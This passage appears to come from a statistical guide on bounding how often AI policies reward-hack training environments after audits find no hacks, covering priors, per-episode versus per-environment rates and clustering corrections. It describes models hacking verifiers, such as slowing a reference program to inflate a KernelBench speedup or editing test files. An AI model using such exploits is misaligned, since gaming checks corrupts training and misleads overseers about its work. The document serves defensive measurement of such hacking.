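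Take 22% as the prior probability that one environment is hackable, and suppose that the probing policy would then hack it in 5% of episodes. Ten episodes would all be clean with probability 0.95^10, or 60%. The probability that the environment is hackable after ten clean episodes is:

(0.22 × 0.60) / (0.22 × 0.60 + 0.78) = 14%

Ten clean episodes have lowered the probability by only about a third. It would take 33 clean episodes to get it below 5% and 65 to get it below 1%.

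This result depends on the assumed 5% as much as the pool's result depended on the alternative. If the policy hacked a hackable environment in only 0.5% of episodes, ten clean episodes would leave a 21% probability that the environment is hackable. Strong attackers do much better than 5% on unrepaired tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reports a separate test on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 23% of attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 70%, without hints about known exploits. These averages include tasks that the models never hacked, so the rates on hackable tasks were higher. At 23%, ten clean episodes would reduce the probability to 2%.

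A developer should not apply the 14% to all 200 environments in the example audit and conclude that about 29 of them are hackable. If the two assumptions were right, each environment would have a 91% chance of producing ten clean episodes, and all 200 would do so about once in 100 million audits. The clean audit therefore shows that at least one assumption was wrong, but the count of zero cannot show which. Far fewer than 22% of the environments may be hackable, or 22% may be hackable but this probing policy hacks them in only one episode in 2,000, in which case the audit would come out clean 80% of the time.

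### How much evidence a clean audit carries

All of these updates have the same form. The odds of a hypothesis after the audit are its odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which compares the chance of the result under that hypothesis with its chance under the alternative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the ratio for a clean result when the question is whether the rate has a worrying value, p_u, or an acceptable one, p_s:

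[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

A ratio of 1 means that the result carries no evidence, and a ratio near 0 means that it nearly rules out the worrying rate. The paper takes the acceptable rate to be half the worrying one. For 2,000 clean episodes and even odds at the start, this gives:

| Worrying rate | Acceptable rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the worrying rate after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
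| 1% | 0.5% | 0.00004 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.37 | 27% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.90 | 47.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.0005% | 0.99 | 49.75% |

A clean audit of a given size provides less evidence about a rarer hack. When the worrying and acceptable rates are both small, the likelihood ratio depends almost entirely on the number of episodes times the difference between the two rates, so if both rates are ten times lower, the same evidence takes about ten times as many episodes. If the acceptable rate is half the worrying rate, shifting the odds tenfold takes 4,602 clean episodes at a worrying rate of 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. How large a shift the developer should require depends on the consequences of a wrong decision.

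The paper also compares a clean result with a single observed failure. In a test of 520 trials with a worrying rate of 1%, the clean result is the stronger evidence. A single failure would even favour the acceptable rate, because the worrying rate would produce about five on average. For rarer hacks, a single failure is the stronger evidence. At a worrying rate of 0.01%, it nearly doubles the odds of that rate, while a clean result lowers them by less than 3%.

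### Predicting the training run

The developer ultimately cares about episodes that have not happened yet. Under the uniform prior, the chance that n episodes are all clean is 1/(n + 1), and the chance that n + N episodes are all clean is 1/(n + N + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that N more episodes will be clean, given that the first n were:

(n + 1) / (n + N + 1)

With N = 1 this is Laplace's rule of succession. After 2,000 clean episodes, the next one will be clean with probability 2,001/2,002, and the next 2,000 will all be clean with probability about 50%. Littlewood and Strigini derived the same result for running time. After any period without a failure, an observer with no other knowledge should give even odds to another failure-free period of the same length.

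The chance of no hack would be 7% for one of Xiaomi's batches of about 25,000 episodes and 0.2% for a run of a million. The Jeffreys prior gives 71% for another 2,000 episodes and 4.5% for the million. Both priors make a hack during the million-episode run very likely. The choice between the two "neutral" priors changed the bound by a third, but it changes the chance of no hack in that run more than twentyfold.

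A prior can give some probability to the environment pool having no exploits, in which case no hacks will occur however long the run lasts. Strigini and Povyakalo look for the positive exploit rate that minimizes the predicted chance of a clean future run. A very high rate would have shown up in the audit and a very low one would cause few hacks later, so the worst rate lies in between. For a developer who starts with even odds that the pool has no exploits and then sees 2,000 clean episodes, the worst rate is about one hack in 2,300 episodes, and the worst-case chance that the next 2,000 episodes are clean is 83%. Over the next million episodes, that chance falls to just above 50%, the prior probability of no exploit, so almost all the reassurance comes from the prior rather than the audit. Other researchers have since used worst-case priors to assess driverless cars.

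The posterior also gives a distribution for the number of hacks in a future run. For a future sample as large as the first, Tuyl and colleagues recommend a "Rule of Four". Under the uniform prior, the next 2,000 episodes will contain at most four hacks with at least 95% probability. For the million-episode run, the expected number of hacks is about 500. There is a 5% chance of more than about 1,500, which is the number expected at the upper bound of 0.15%, and a 5% chance of fewer than about 25.

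These figures assume the policy stays as it was in the audit. Training will change it, so the run could contain far more than 1,500 hacks.

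## Choosing between a rate per episode and a share of environments

Pools with very different shares of exploitable environments can have the same hack rate per episode. Suppose a pool has 10,000 environments and a run of a million episodes visits each one 100 times. If only five environments have an exploit and the policy uses it every time, the run produces 500 hacks. If half of the environments have an exploit that the policy uses once in 1,000 episodes, the run also produces about 500. The hack rate per episode is about 0.05% in both cases, but the share of environments with an exploit is 0.05% in the first and 50% in the second.

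Let q be the probability that the policy hacks in an episode of one particular environment. The hack rate per episode is the average of q over the pool. The hackable share within k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − q)^k, the chance of at least one hack in k independent attempts. The two are equal when k = 1, but the share rises with k while the rate stays the same, so a hackable share means little without the number of attempts. In the pool where half the environments have a rarely used exploit, the share is 0.5% within ten attempts and 32% within 1,000.

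The share of hackable environments is at least as high as the rate of hacks per episode if every environment gets the same number of episodes. But training may sample environments unevenly. If the five hackable environments supply a fifth of all episodes, a fifth of the training episodes are hacks, although only one environment in 2,000 is hackable.

Developers need the rate per episode, weighted by how often training visits each environment, to estimate how much hacked data training will contain. If they want to know how many environments need repair, they need the share. Repair can be cheap. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* estimates that its automated attack-and-repair loop costs $1.45 per task in model fees for Terminal Bench and $4.42 for KernelBench.

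The rate per episode also omits how hacks are spread across environments, and at the same rate, training can reinforce widely spread hacks more than concentrated ones. Xiaomi's method scores each attempt against the average for its task, so if the policy hacks one environment in all 16 attempts, training reinforces none of them. If the 16 hacks instead occur in 16 different environments, each alongside 15 honest failures, training reinforces all of them.

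### Shares and rates in published audits

The largest public audit of this kind, *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), set out to measure the share of tasks that can be hacked. The team gave three frontier models the instructions for 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and told them to pass the verifier without doing the work. After more than 40,000 attempts, or over 21 per task, 395 tasks looked hackable. The team attacked those again and confirmed 331. The dataset has 3,632 hacks in 6,289 attempts at the confirmed tasks, a rate of 58% that applies only to those tasks and not to the full pool.

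Two later papers report the same 3,632 hacks but different shares of hackable tasks. Zhong and colleagues count 323 hackable tasks out of 1,968, or 16%, though that total includes 108 tasks twice. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* counts 409 out of 1,860, or 22%. For SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks, the three papers nearly agree, with 241, 238 and 238. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best known of the five benchmarks, they give 14, 13 and 47 out of 89 tasks, so one could defend a hackable share of either 15% or 53%. Since the number of hacks is the same each time, the papers presumably differ in how they matched hacks to tasks or in what they accepted as confirmation.

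The October paper's separate test on 102 Terminal Bench tasks gives both a rate per episode and a share of environments for the same attacks. Three stronger models made three fresh attempts at each task, before and after the automated repairs. In the paper's "unhinted" condition, the attacker knew the task and was told to hack it, but saw neither the verifier's code nor a list of known exploits. An attempt counted only if it earned full reward and the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, confirmed a hack.

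| Attacker | Repairs | Tasks with at least one hack | Attempts with a hack | Tasks expected if all were equally easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | before | 87.3% | 69.9% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5 | after | 17.6% | 12.1% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | before | 68.6% | 43.5% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | after | 12.7% | 7.8% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | before | 37.3% | 23.2% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | after | 12.7% | 8.2% | 23% |

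*Unhinted attacks on 102 tasks, from Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments. The last column is calculated from the attempts column.*

After the repairs, Opus 5's percentages correspond to hacks on 18 tasks and in 37 of 306 attempts. Those 18 tasks received 54 attempts in total, so Opus 5 hacked them 69% of the time. If it had been equally likely to hack every task, its 37 hacks would have been spread over nearly twice as many tasks. Attempts at the same task therefore tend to have similar outcomes, and the intracluster correlation measures how similar they are. The 69% is probably too high for hackable tasks in general, because the evaluation will have missed most of the tasks that Opus 5 rarely hacks. For example, an exploit that it uses in 5% of attempts has only a 14% chance of appearing in three attempts.

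Repairs can reduce the rate of hacks per episode more than the share of environments that can be hacked. In Zhong and colleagues' earlier version of the loop, tested on 77 Terminal Bench tasks, the success rate of Gemini's hacking attempts fell by 57%, from 39.2% to 16.7%, while the share of tasks it could hack within three attempts fell by 46%, from 55.8% to 30.3%. A developer who reported only the success rate per attempt would overstate how many tasks the repairs had fixed.

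In the October evaluation, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Opus 5 hacked any of the 53 repaired KernelBench tasks in three unhinted attempts per task, although attackers who could read the verifier's code still broke most of them. If the tasks were a random sample and the attempts independent, each model's 159 attempts without a hack would give an upper bound of 1.9% on its hack rate per attempt, and the 53 tasks would give an upper bound of 5.5% on the share of tasks it can hack within three attempts. Gemini, which had hacked the fewest Terminal Bench tasks before the repairs, hacked 1.9% of the KernelBench tasks and succeeded in 1.9% of its attempts, as would happen if it hacked a single task all three times.

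Many reports give only one of the two quantities. Zhong and colleagues cite a June 2025 finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Without counts by task, readers can't tell whether o3 hacked about 30% of the tasks every time or every task in about 30% of runs.

The rate may also use another unit, such as a sequence of games. In the text-game study by Roth and colleagues, the hack rates that compare twelve models are per sequence of three games with shared memory, and a sequence counts as hacked if any of its games contains a hack. GPT-5.4's 8.5% could therefore mean anything from 2.8% to 8.5% of games. Dividing the sequence rate by the number of games would not give a reliable rate per game, because in a separate test with sequences of ten games, models often played several games before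 their first hack and then almost always hacked again.

Published zeros have the same problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared zero and near-zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI made repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with success judged over 30 attempts, and Google counted challenges with at least one success in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on difficulty. A zero of OpenAI's kind bounds q for a single task, whereas a zero of either other kind bounds a share of tasks. A reported 0% with no denominator gives no bound, and it may be a small nonzero rate that the developer rounded down.

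### What ten attempts in 200 environments rule out

In the example audit, 2,000 clean episodes give an upper bound of 0.15% on the hack rate per episode. To bound the share of environments, the developer treats each environment as one trial and counts it as positive if any of its ten episodes contains a hack. All 200 trials were negative, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/200, or 1.5%. With 95% confidence, this policy would hack at most 1.5% of the environments in the pool within ten attempts.

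The 1.5% bound holds however similar the ten episodes in an environment are, because the calculation uses only each environment's overall result. The 0.15% bound depends on that similarity. If the policy hacks some environments every time and never hacks the rest, the second to tenth episodes in each environment add no information, and the rate per episode could be as high as 1.5%.

Environments with rarely used exploits need a further step. Suppose a share h of the pool has an exploit that the policy uses in a fraction q of episodes. Ten episodes reveal such an exploit with probability 1 − (1 − q)^10, so a randomly drawn environment tests positive with probability h × [1 − (1 − q)^10]. The audit bounds this product at 1.5%, and dividing gives the bound on h:

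h ≈ (3/200) / [1 − (1 − q)^10]

For q = 5%, ten episodes have a 40% chance of showing the exploit, and the bound is 3.7% of environments. For q = 1%, the chance is 9.6% and the bound is about 16%. For q = 0.1%, the formula gives 150%, so every environment in the pool could have an exploit of this kind.

Veterinarians use the same calculation to look for disease, with herds in place of environments and animals in place of episodes. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* describes a survey that should detect the virus if 5% of herds have it and 30% of the animals in those herds carry it. The software calculated a sample of 62 herds, with nine animals from each. If we replace 200 with 62, ten with nine and q with 30% in the formula above, and use the exact value instead of the rule of three, the bound is just under 5%.

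The developer has to choose q, because the count of zero does not determine it. A natural choice is the lowest q that would matter in training. With 16 attempts per visit, an exploit with q = 5% would appear in more than half of the visits to its environment, and one with q = 0.1% in about one visit in 63.

### More environments or more attempts

The developer could have used the 2,000 episodes differently. The table shows how the bound on the share of environments with an exploit depends on how often the policy uses the exploit.

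| Use of the exploit | 2,000 environments, once each | 200 environments, 10 times each | 20 environments, 100 times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode | 0.15% | 1.5% | 14% |
| 20% of episodes | 0.75% | 1.7% | 14% |
| 5% of episodes | 3.0% | 3.7% | 14% |
| 1% of episodes | 15% | 16% | 22% |
| 0.1% of episodes | no bound | no bound | no bound |

Spreading episodes across more environments gives the lowest bound in every row that has a bound. The advantage is tenfold for an exploit that the policy uses every time, but slight for one that it uses in 1% of episodes, because ten attempts at the same environment would seldom show that exploit more than once.

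A randomly drawn environment yields k clean episodes with probability equal to the average of (1 − q)^k over the pool. An audit of n episodes covers n/k environments, so the chance that every episode is clean is this average raised to the power n/k. By the power mean inequality, that chance never falls as k grows, so for any pool, an audit of n episodes with more attempts per environment is at least as likely to miss the hacks. If the policy always hacks in 1% of environments and never in the others, an audit comes out clean 82% of the time with 20 environments, 13% of the time with 200, and about twice in a billion audits with 2,000.

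Studies of benchmark accuracy also favour running new items over repeating the same ones. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), running every item three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that put new items first. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found on 99 Python problems that repetition could narrow the uncertainty interval by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. It recommends running each problem two or three times in a pilot to learn how much the runs vary, then using the rest of the budget for new problems.

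Such a pilot makes sense in an audit too, because one episode per environment cannot show whether hacks cluster. Running more episodes per environment also makes sense when setting up an environment takes more resources than running it, or when the pool has fewer environments than the budget has episodes. An attacker that sees its own failed attempts, like the one in Zhong and colleagues' repair loop, may also learn from them, and the formula that assumes independent attempts then understates how many hacks the extra episodes can find. Bercovich and colleagues went broad first and deep afterwards, which suits a developer who wants to repair environments as well as count them.

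Cutting episodes short is a poor way to fit more environments into a budget. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proves that when the decisive event comes at the end of a run, a budget yields only as many observations as complete runs, because unfinished runs give no information about the outcome. If an agent edits the test file in its last step, a run stopped before then would not show the exploit.

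Testing has to include many environments of each kind in the pool. Between 2007 and 2010, a European survey took more than 13,000 samples from deer and related animals in 22 countries to look for chronic wasting disease, a fatal brain disease, and found no cases. Only 74 of the samples came from reindeer, according to *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* (Ricci, Allende and colleagues, 2017). The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023% for the whole survey and about 4% for reindeer. In 2016 Norway found Europe's first case, in a wild reindeer. Similarly, a developer who finds no exploits in 2,000 environments, 74 of them office tasks, has an upper bound of about 4% for office tasks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) makes the related point that a team choosing 40 coding tasks for a benchmark also chooses how many independent sources they come from. If twenty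 environments share one verifier, a single exploit may work in all of them or none.

### Clearing a single environment

A bound on the share does not identify which environments have exploits. To bound the exploit rate in a particular environment, the developer needs enough clean episodes from that environment alone. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 299 clean trials as the number needed for a bound of 1%. Bringing each of the 200 environments below 1% would take 59,800 episodes, about thirty times the example's budget. If the policy's true rate were 1% in every environment, about ten of the 200 would still produce 299 clean episodes by chance.

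Ten clean episodes give an upper bound of 26% on the exploit rate for a single environment. The October evaluation reports that Opus 5 could hack 295 tasks before the repairs, and that 201 of these showed no hack in three unhinted attempts afterwards. This is good evidence that the repairs worked overall, but three clean attempts at any one of the 201 tasks are compatible with an exploit that Opus 5 uses half the time.

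An environment with a low exploit rate can also contain a serious exploit. KernelBench reports speed as the reference program's running time divided by the submitted program's, so a model can raise its score by slowing down the reference. In one task, a model that could read the verifier's code did this and obtained a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Zhong and colleagues then found no use of the trick in 49 attempts by attackers who could not read the code. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 5.9% on how often those attackers use it. A policy that found the trick during training would still earn a very large reward.

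### When the audit covers the whole training set

The bound of 1.5% assumes that the 200 environments are a sample from a much larger pool. If they are the entire training set, the bound does not apply, and the only uncertainty is about exploits that the policy did not happen to use in its ten attempts at each environment. If M of the 200 environments have an exploit that the policy uses with probability q per attempt, the chance of a clean audit is (1 − q)^(10M), and the developer can rule out any M for which this is below 5%.

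For exploits that the policy uses at least half the time, even M = 1 is ruled out. At most one environment can have an exploit with q = 20%, at most five with q = 5%, and at most 29 with q = 1%. The bounds for q = 5% and q = 1% are 2.5% and 14.5% of the training set, compared with 3.7% and 16% when only a sample of environments is tested. Full coverage helps most with frequent exploits and little with rare ones, because the number of attempts is what limits the bound for rare exploits.

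Auditing every environment makes the bound on the rate more robust. If q is the exploit rate in an environment and each of the 200 environments gets ten independent episodes, the chance of a clean audit is the product of (1 − q)^10 over all environments. For a given average rate p, this product is largest when q is the same everywhere, so it cannot exceed (1 − p)^2,000. The 0.15% bound therefore holds however unevenly the exploits are spread. A sample of environments could miss a few that the policy hacks every time, but an audit of every environment will catch them. The 0.15% bound carries over to training only if training uses the environments equally often.

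Partial coverage falls in between. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the standard formula for a benchmark of N items of which an evaluator tests M. The variance due to differences between items is multiplied by 1 − M/N. Testing 200 environments out of 10,000 reduces it by only 2%, so the developer can ignore the correction. Testing 200 out of 400 halves it, so the correction matters. For an exploit that the policy uses every time, finding none in those 200 gives an upper bound of four environments with the exploit among the 400, or 1%.

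Surveys of animal disease can correct for finite population size at two levels. *A meta-analysis-guided sampling plan*, written for 14 diseases in India, adjusts for the number of villages and the number of animals in each. An auditor can adjust only for the number of environments, because the number of possible episodes in each environment is unlimited.

Once the audit has covered every environment, extra episodes have to revisit environments already sampled, but they need not be identical repeats. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, a plan that only added items stopped improving when it ran out of them, and a plan that then varied the prompt wording did better. An audit can similarly give the probing policy different instructions for finding hacks. Environments that the developer adds or changes after the audit need their own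 audit.

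## Correcting for episodes that are not independent

The example audit's upper bound on the hack rate per episode is 0.15% if all 2,000 episodes are independent, and 1.5% if the ten episodes in each environment always have the same outcome. The correct bound lies between the two and depends on how similar outcomes are within each environment, which cannot be determined from a clean audit.

### Where dependence comes from

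The most obvious source of dependence is repeated runs in the same environment. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a test in which a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times and succeeded in about 20% of runs. The agent failed all eight attempts on 83 tasks and succeeded in all eight on 10. If all runs had been independent with the same chance of success, about 23 tasks would have had eight failures and almost certainly none would have had eight successes.

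Episodes can be correlated even if they don't influence each other. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed logs in which a small Llama model attempted 500 mathematics problems in five separate sessions. The success rate on each problem hardly changed between sessions, and almost all of the correlation came from some problems being harder than others. Likewise, ten fresh episodes in one environment may be independent given that environment's hack rate. But the auditor doesn't know that rate, and all ten may be clean because the environment has no exploit.

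Running the same prompt with different random seeds does not make the episodes independent. Larsen (*The Instability of Safety*, 2026) gave four small models 876 harmful prompts, ran each prompt with five seeds, and had a judge label every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. At temperature 1.0, the most random setting tested, the label changed between seeds for 12% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model. For the rest, all five answers got the same label.

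Environments can also resemble each other because they come from one template or share a test harness. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, judges found a hack in 82.5% of their decisions on the entity-overlap task family and in 16.3% on the no-signal family. Twenty environments from either family would give much less information about a mixed pool's hack rate than twenty drawn from across the pool. KernelBench's tasks have a common evaluation structure, so an attack on one often works on others.

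A third source of dependence is the model, because every episode in the example comes from the same one. In the text games of Roth and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini never opened a hidden solution file. If such files were the only exploits in a pool, a model that never opens them would produce only clean episodes, however many the auditor ran. The bound would be correct for that model but could be badly wrong for another. Adding models helps, but models also share habits. Bay and Yearick cite Kohli's work on nine different judge models, whose errors were so correlated that the nine were worth about two independent votes.

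Finally, an attacker may build on its earlier attempts. In the KernelBench runs for *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, the attacking agents shared notes across tasks, so an idea from one task could guide the attack on the next. Such attempts need to be counted differently, while the first two sources of dependence have a standard correction.

### The design effect

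The correction uses the intracluster correlation, ρ (rho). When hacks are rare, ρ is almost exactly the chance that a second episode in an environment is a hack, given that the first one was. It is 0 if the first hack makes a second no more likely, and 1 if episodes in the same environment always have the same outcome.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. With m episodes per environment, the variance of the total number of hacks is larger than it would be for independent episodes by a factor called the design effect:

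1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of episodes divided by the design effect. For ten episodes per environment and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 2,000 episodes are equivalent to 1,053 independent ones. Using 1,053 in the rule of three raises the bound from 0.15% to 0.28%. At ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, the effective sample size is 364 and the bound is 0.82%.

A modest correlation therefore greatly reduces the effective sample size when there are many episodes per environment. Bay and Yearick point out that the effective size of a cluster cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, even a thousand episodes in one environment give less information about the average rate than two independent episodes.

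### The beta-binomial bound

The design effect describes the variance of a count, but the upper bound from an audit that found no exploits depends on the probability of observing zero. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls substituting an effective sample size into a binomial formula a first-order heuristic. The exact Clopper-Pearson bound also requires a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size is usually not a whole number.

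Official statisticians also face this problem. When a survey finds no cases, the estimated variance is zero and the effective sample size is undefined. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017) address this in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, which sets out rules for publishing American health data. Under these rules, staff use the ordinary sample size and refer the figure to a reviewer. For the example audit, that would restore the uncorrected count of 2,000, as if ρ were zero.

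The beta-binomial model is a sounder approach. It gives each environment its own hack rate and assumes that these rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. Episodes are independent given their environment's rate. The Beta distribution here describes how rates vary across environments, not a developer's prior beliefs about a single rate, as it did earlier. The average hack rate is p = a/(a + b), and the correlation between episodes in the same environment is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1).

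After j clean episodes in an environment, the chance that the next one is a hack falls from a/(a + b) to a/(a + b + j), because the clean episodes make it less likely that this environment has an exploit. The chance that all m episodes are clean is the product of the chances for each step:

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)

The bound is the value of p at which this product, raised to the power of 200 for the 200 environments, equals 5%.

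For small rates, a shortcut is to count each episode as a fraction of an independent one. An episode that follows j clean episodes in the same environment counts as (a + b)/(a + b + j). At ρ = 0.5, a + b is 1, so the second episode counts as a half, the third as a third and the tenth as a tenth. Together the ten count as 2.93 independent episodes and the whole audit counts as 586, which gives a bound of 0.51%. At ρ = 0.1, a + b is 9, the ten episodes count as 7.0 and the bound is 0.21%.

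Both bounds are lower than those from the design effect, which is based on the variance of the total number of hacks. An environment that the policy hacks in ten episodes out of ten adds ten hacks to that total, which greatly increases the variance. But an audit stops being clean after one hack, so the other nine make no difference. Extra episodes in the same environment also remain somewhat useful, because they can reveal exploits that the policy seldom uses. At ρ = 0.5, a hundred episodes in an environment are equivalent to 5.2 independent ones under the beta-binomial model, compared with at most two under the design effect.

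The model's weak point is the shape of the Beta distribution, because pools with the same p and ρ can have different chances of a clean audit. The chance is highest if some environments have no exploit and the policy hacks all the others equally often. The table includes this least favourable pattern.

| ρ | Design effect | Beta-binomial | Least favourable pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
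| 0.1 | 0.28% | 0.21% | 0.23% |
| 0.5 | 0.82% | 0.51% | 0.75% |
| 0.67 | 1.0% | 0.70% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The upper bound from the design effect is never below the bound under the least favourable pattern, so a developer who distrusts the assumption of a Beta distribution can use it as a cautious figure. The choice of ρ matters more than the choice of method, because it can change the bound tenfold.

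### Borrowing a correlation from audits that found hacks

A clean audit contains no information about ρ. The usual estimator, which Bay and Yearick give for logs of repeated attempts, compares the variation between tasks with the variation within them. If no episode is a hack, both are zero, so the estimate is zero divided by zero. When no hacks occur, a pool in which they would be scattered looks the same as one in which they would be concentrated. The developer has to take ρ from another audit that did find hacks.

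The evaluation of repaired Terminal Bench tasks described in the previous section is a good candidate, since it reports results by task and by attempt. Claude Opus 5, attacking without hints, hacked 17.6% of 102 tasks within three attempts and succeeded in 12.1% of attempts. The other 82.4% of tasks had three clean attempts. Under the beta-binomial model, the chance of three clean attempts is:

(1 − p) × [1 − p(1 − ρ)] × [1 − p(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)]

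With p = 12.1%, this equals 82.4% when ρ is about 0.67. For 200 environments with ten clean episodes each, that ρ gives a bound of about 0.70%, nearly five times the uncorrected figure.

This estimate of ρ comes from only 18 hacked tasks and 37 hacks. The percentages don't show how many of the 18 tasks were hacked once, twice or three times. Between one and nine must have been hacked in all three attempts, and calculating the correlation directly gives 0.48 to 0.72 across those cases. The corresponding bounds are 0.49% and 0.78%, before allowing for sampling error.

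The same paper reports enough pairs of percentages to test how well a value borrowed from one setting holds in another. The last two columns of the table below apply the same calculation to several attackers and benchmarks after the repairs. A verifier-aware attacker is one that could read the verifier's code.

| Benchmark and attacker | Tasks hacked | Attempts with a hack | Implied ρ | Bound for the example audit |
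|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench, Opus 5, unhinted | 17.6% | 12.1% | 0.67 | 0.70% |
| Terminal Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol, unhinted | 12.7% | 7.8% | 0.58 | 0.59% |
| Terminal Bench, Opus 5, verifier-aware | 71.6% | 63.1% | 0.75 | 0.83% |
| SETA, Opus 5, unhinted | 50.3% | 35.1% | 0.56 | 0.58% |
| KernelBench, Opus 5, verifier-aware | 88.7% | 81.1% | 0.66 | 0.69% |
| KernelBench, GPT-5.6 Sol, verifier-aware | 90.6% | 62.9% | 0.16 | 0.25% |

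Most of the values lie between 0.5 and 0.8, but in the last row, two attackers with the same access to the same 53 tasks differ by a factor of four. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains that this can happen because the correlation depends on both how much the tasks differ and how consistently the agent behaves on each one. A value of ρ, like a hack rate, is therefore specific to a combination of policy and task pool.

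GPT-5.6 Sol's low value also comes from a pool of tasks unlike one that passes an audit. The model could hack nearly every KernelBench task, so the tasks did not differ much in this respect. In a pool that produces 2,000 clean episodes, most environments probably have no exploit that the policy uses, and any that do would differ noticeably from the rest.

Data on task success point the same way. The within-task variation in *Contain, Conform, Compare* implies a ρ of about 0.66 for solving coding tasks, and Bay and Yearick found values of 0.41 to 0.61 for answering mathematics problems correctly. Neither result concerns hacks, so both are supporting evidence at best.

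Medical data give a reason to expect lower values. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance of severe maternal morbidity study* lists correlations among patients of the same hospital for dozens of complications. The ρ was 0.231 for severe pre-eclampsia, which was present in 51% of cases, and 0.005 for uterine rupture, which was present in 0.3%. Most of the rare complications had low values. If hacks were as weakly correlated as uterine ruptures, the correction would be negligible.

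Exploits are probably more strongly correlated within an environment than ruptures are within a hospital. One rupture implies only a slightly higher risk for the hospital's next patient, since ruptures are rare even in bad hospitals, but a policy that finds a way past a verifier can often repeat it. Opus 5 hacked the 18 tasks in 69% of attempts, although hacks were uncommon across the whole benchmark. ρ would be low if nearly every environment had an exploit and the policy stumbled on it only once in a thousand episodes.

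The best value of ρ to borrow would come from the developer's own earlier audits that used the same probing policy and similar environments. Without such audits, a developer can report the bound at several values of ρ. For the example audit, the bound rises from 0.2% to 0.8% as ρ increases from 0.1 to almost 0.75, and a bound of 1.5% holds for any ρ. Running one episode in each of 2,000 randomly drawn environments would have avoided the problem, but it would have required setting up ten times as many environments.

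### Environments from the same template

The same calculation applies when environments share templates. Suppose the 200 environments come from 20 templates, with ten environments each, and the developer wants to bound the share of environments that the model would hack within ten attempts. The template is now the cluster, and each environment is a trial that counts as positive if any of its episodes was a hack. If the correlation between environments from the same template is 0.5, the bound rises from 1.5% to about 5%. If environments from the same template always give the same result, the audit has only 20 independent trials and the bound is 14%.

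A simple random sample from the whole pool does not need this correction, even if the pool contains many near-copies, because two sampled environments are no more alike than any two that training will use. The correction is necessary if the developer samples whole templates, or takes the first tasks in a file, as Rajan did with SWE-bench Verified. It is also necessary for a claim about future environments from new templates, because random sampling from the old pool does not cover those.

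### How a report can hide the dependence

Readers lose information when a developer leaves out the unit of the count, as Anthropic did in its 2023 model card for Claude 2. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examines the card, which describes a test with 328 harmful prompts. In four cases, the model's response scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt.

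But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The four cases are prompts, and the card does not give the rate of harmful responses, which is the rate users would care about because they receive responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, there could have been between four and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.22% of the total. The only clue to the correlation between responses to the same prompt is that, in one of the four cases, about half of the samples were harmful.

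Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 2*, described the model as twice as good as its predecessor at giving harmless responses but did not specify the unit.

The ambiguity would have remained if there had been zero cases instead of four. Zero out of 328 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.91%, while zero out of 1,640 responses, treated as independent, gives 0.18%. A developer could have published either number. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reviewed nine public disclosures by AI developers and found none that reported the dependence between samples. It recommends stating the unit, the number of samples per prompt and ρ. It also recommends giving both the exact bound for the nominal count and a bound from a model of the clustering.

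### An adaptive campaign counts as one trial

No value of ρ gives the correct number of independent attempts when each attempt depends on the one before. Suppose an attacker makes a hundred attempts at an environment and uses the verifier's response to each one to adjust its plan. If it starts with a wrong assumption about the verifier, all hundred attempts may fail for that one reason. The attacker also has more information by the hundredth attempt than at the first, so the chance of a hack can change between attempts, and the audit has no single per-attempt hack rate to estimate.

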